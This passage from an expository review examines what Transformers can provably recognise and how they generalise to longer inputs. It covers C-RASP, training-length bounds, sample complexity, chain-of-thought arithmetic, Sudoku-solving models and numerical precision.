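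The balance is the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the language with bbaa, the balance can go below zero only by passing through −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. A program can count how many times a b has brought the balance to −1 and how many times a b has brought it to −2, and require the two counts to be equal whenever the balance reaches −2 or 0. The string bbabaa fails at its fourth symbol, because by then a b has brought the balance to −2 twice but to −1 only once.

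This trick fails with aabb because the balance reaches 2 in some blocks but not in others. After many ab blocks, the total number of visits to 2 can be far below the number of blocks, so a second visit within one block can't be detected from the totals.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalised much better on one of the two languages than on the other. Across a broad set of regular languages, C-RASP predicted the results better than any earlier classification, including the class in Li and Cotterell's theorem.

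The two sets of experiments disagree about cases such as bounded brackets, plausibly because they tested different lengths. Li and Cotterell tested at up to 12.5 times the longest training length, and Yang, Veseli and colleagues at three times. Li and Cotterell offer a similar explanation for why their results differ from an earlier report that Transformers can recognise equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Since one extra symbol changes an average less in a longer string, a trained model could count well enough for 150 symbols and go wrong before 500. If so, C-RASP better predicts moderate extrapolation, and the smaller class describes what trained models can still recognise on much longer strings.

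### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues proved that every C-RASP language has a sufficient training length, but they did not show how to find it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no general method can find it, even for programs that nest counts only two deep.

Suppose a learner knows that the target program has at most $c$ symbols. For some length $N$, any two programs of that size that define different languages disagree on a string no longer than $N$. If the learner could calculate $N$ from $c$, it could collect the answers for all strings up to that length and discard every program that gets one wrong. The remaining programs would all define the same language.

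The proof shows that such a calculation would also solve Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a method to decide whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists. The proof relies on a C-RASP program that checks a multiplication. To represent $2 \times 3 = 6$, take a string that starts with xx, followed by three blocks, each containing zz, a y, two marked z's and a marked y. The program checks that the surplus of plain z's over marked z's equals the number of x's at each y and is zero at each marked y. Every string that passes has as many plain z's as the product of its x's and its y's. Such checks can be combined to write, for any polynomial equation, a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. If $N$ were computable, one could try every string up to length $N$ and see whether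 the program accepts any of them.

For models that also round inside attention, the training length a learner needs is computable, but it can be exponential in the size of the model. For example, a one-layer model with $p$ bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. It differs from a model that rejects everything only on strings of at least $2^p$ symbols, so with 16 bits the learner would need a training string of at least 65,536 symbols to tell the two apart.

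Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why generalisation in experiments is only partial and breaks down at long enough lengths. That is possible, but unconvincing for the languages in these tests, because the bounds describe the worst program of a given size and the program for repetitions of ab is only two lines long. An ideal learner biased towards short programs would probably need only quite short strings to find it. When a trained model fails on that language, the cause is more likely to be the way gradient descent searches.

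### Few long strings or many short ones

Henry and colleagues add the number of training strings to the calculation. Their learner, Guess & Check, draws weights at random until they fit all the training data. Nobody could train a model this way, but it shares one tendency that researchers attribute to real training, which is to end up with functions that many different weight settings compute.

Their bound contains a length $C$ that depends on the models involved. Below $C$ it guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Above $C$, the number of strings needed is proportional to

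$$\frac{1}{\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right]}$$

where $K$ is the training length, $s$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With two symbols and $C = 20$, the probability is about one in a million at $K = 20$ and 0.56 at $K = 40$. Doubling the length of the strings therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of about 590,000.

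One of their test languages, the set of strings that contain all 15 symbols of the alphabet, shows why. A random string of length 15 has about three chances in a million of belonging to it, so a training set of short random strings would contain almost no positive examples. At length 75 the chance is about 92%.

The experiments testing this used ordinary training and 32-bit models, which were tested on strings five times as long as those in the training set. The three families of tasks were detecting all the symbols of an alphabet, counting alternations between blocks of a's and b's, and listing which symbols have followed the current one. More complex targets needed longer training strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. With a fixed number of training tokens, using fewer strings that were long enough worked better than using more short ones. The size of the model in training mattered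 less than the bound implies.

The theory describes the general form of this trade-off but gives no usable numbers. Henry and colleagues prove that any bound of this kind on $C$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, which is about four billion for 32-bit numbers. In practice, training succeeded with strings far shorter than that.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, apply the same idealised learner directly to C-RASP programs, with test strings from the same distribution as the training strings. If a program exists, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the depth times the width of the model being trained. A bound based on counting the model's weights would grow with depth times width squared. They ran no experiments.

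### Arithmetic with a chain of thought

PARITY has no C-RASP program unless the model may write intermediate tokens. With them, the model keeps writing a token that stands for "subtract two" as long as twice the number of these tokens is less than the number of a's. If the two end up equal, the number of a's is even. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, extend this idea to programs with several counters, which are enough for any computation. Without position codes, their proof covers inputs written in unary, where the number 5 is aaaaa. For inputs in general, such as binary numbers, it needs a relative position code.

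Their experiments follow the same split. They trained LLaMA-style decoders on inputs of length 1 to 100 for five number problems: primes, powers of two, division, greatest common divisors and multiplication.

| Input format | Lengths 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position codes | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
| Binary, relative position codes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
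| Binary, no position codes | 64.4–95.0% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

Each entry gives the range over the five problems. The difference is large and in the direction the theorem predicts. Guessing yes or no would score far above 0%, so the scoring presumably requires the whole written calculation to be correct.

The results support the claim that position information matters for binary inputs much more strongly than they support the proof's construction. To read a binary input, the construction adds filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, ends in the digits of the input. For an input of 100 digits this takes more than $10^{30}$ tokens, so a model that handles inputs of that size must be using another method. The models without position codes also did badly on multiplication at lengths they had trained on, so poor length generalisation alone can't explain their results.

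### Sudoku: more layers or more bits

Brösamle and Eckstein's experiment is unusual because two theories imply different remedies for the same failure. The researchers trained small decoders to imitate a search algorithm that solves Sudokus by trying digits and backtracking, with every step written out as a chain of thought. The puzzles were very hard, and each model trained on 20 billion tokens.

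One group of models wrote each solution as a single long text. Another group summarised the state of the search after every 512 tokens of work and continued from that summary alone. With 512-dimensional vectors and 8 heads, the summarising models needed about 6 layers to do well, and more layers added little. At the same size, the models that wrote one long text could handle short solutions, but the 6-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly, even on puzzles whose solutions were much shorter than that. Longer training only partly fixed this.

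Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 construction lets precision grow with the text, so it suggests using more bits. Brösamle and Eckstein's lets the network grow instead, so it suggests a bigger model. They tried both:

- With 8 layers, the models did well at every length, including 16,384 tokens.
- With 6 layers and 32-bit activations in place of bfloat16, the results were much the same as before, and the model trained on the longest solutions still failed.

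The result only modestly supports the theory with growing networks. Two more layers make the network a third larger, and engineers would expect that to help regardless of the theory. The construction also needs far more than 8 layers for texts of this length, so the trained models can't be running it. The result shows more clearly that a shortage of bits in the activations did not limit the models at these lengths.

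A larger summarising model, with 12 layers, was trained only on puzzles whose solutions take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly sampled test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens. If a single wrong token spoils a solution, the result on the hardest puzzles implies at most about one fatal error per 12 million tokens. Each segment stays short however long the search lasts, so the model never has to work at a context length it didn't see in training.

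### When bits do matter

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng et al., 2025) proves that Transformers with low, constant precision can't add long lists of numbers or multiply long integers unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Much smaller models can do both if precision grows logarithmically with input length. The paper's experiments on arithmetic tasks support the importance of precision.

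The two findings are compatible because the tasks require different things from attention. Suppose a model has to add 1,000 single digits in one pass. Attention returns an average, so totals of 4,500 and 4,501 become 4.500 and 4.501. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so around 31 neighbouring totals round to the same value. In 32-bit arithmetic they stay distinct. A model can work around this with extra heads, layers or written steps, but each adds computation.

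Searching for a Sudoku solution involves mostly look-ups, such as which digit is in a cell or which guess came last. These have few possible answers, and each written token removes small errors before the next step. Once a number format is precise enough to pick out the right entry, more bits change nothing. Bfloat16 was evidently precise enough for the algorithm the models learned. If this generalizes, precision matters when a model must pack a large count or sum into a few numbers in a single pass. The 30-operator expressions that Qiao and colleagues gave their agents can't test this, because they involve too few numbers to strain any common format.

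### From small models to large ones

In all these experiments, researchers trained small models from scratch on a single task. They knew the longest string each model had seen, so they could tell whether it was extrapolating. Nobody knows this for a model trained on a large part of the web. Its training data includes lists of primes, nested brackets and long additions at many lengths, along with programs that handle them. If it succeeds on 500 symbols, it may be extrapolating, or it may have seen similar cases.

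The architectures also differ, because Li and Cotterell left out position codes and most released models use rotary ones, which change the class of languages a transformer can recognise. Deployed models also write long chains of thought, and many can run code. A model that can't recognise PARITY in one pass can count the 1s step by step or call a program, so a prediction about one pass is a poor guide to what a user will see.

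The evidence from larger models is thin. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point more training data made little difference. Greater size alone was not enough, which fits the view that length generalisation behaves differently from ordinary accuracy. But addition is one task, and those models are far smaller than current ones. Yang, Veseli and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jobanputra and colleagues, on how pretraining affects what the architecture can do, as evidence that generalisation fails outside C-RASP.

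A perfect score is also the wrong standard for most uses of a large model. In these tests, a single mistake on a string of 500 symbols counts as failure because the theorems concern exact recognition at every length. Someone who asks a chatbot to check the brackets in a page of code wants to know how often it is wrong at that length, and knowing which class of formal languages it can recognize doesn't give that error rate.
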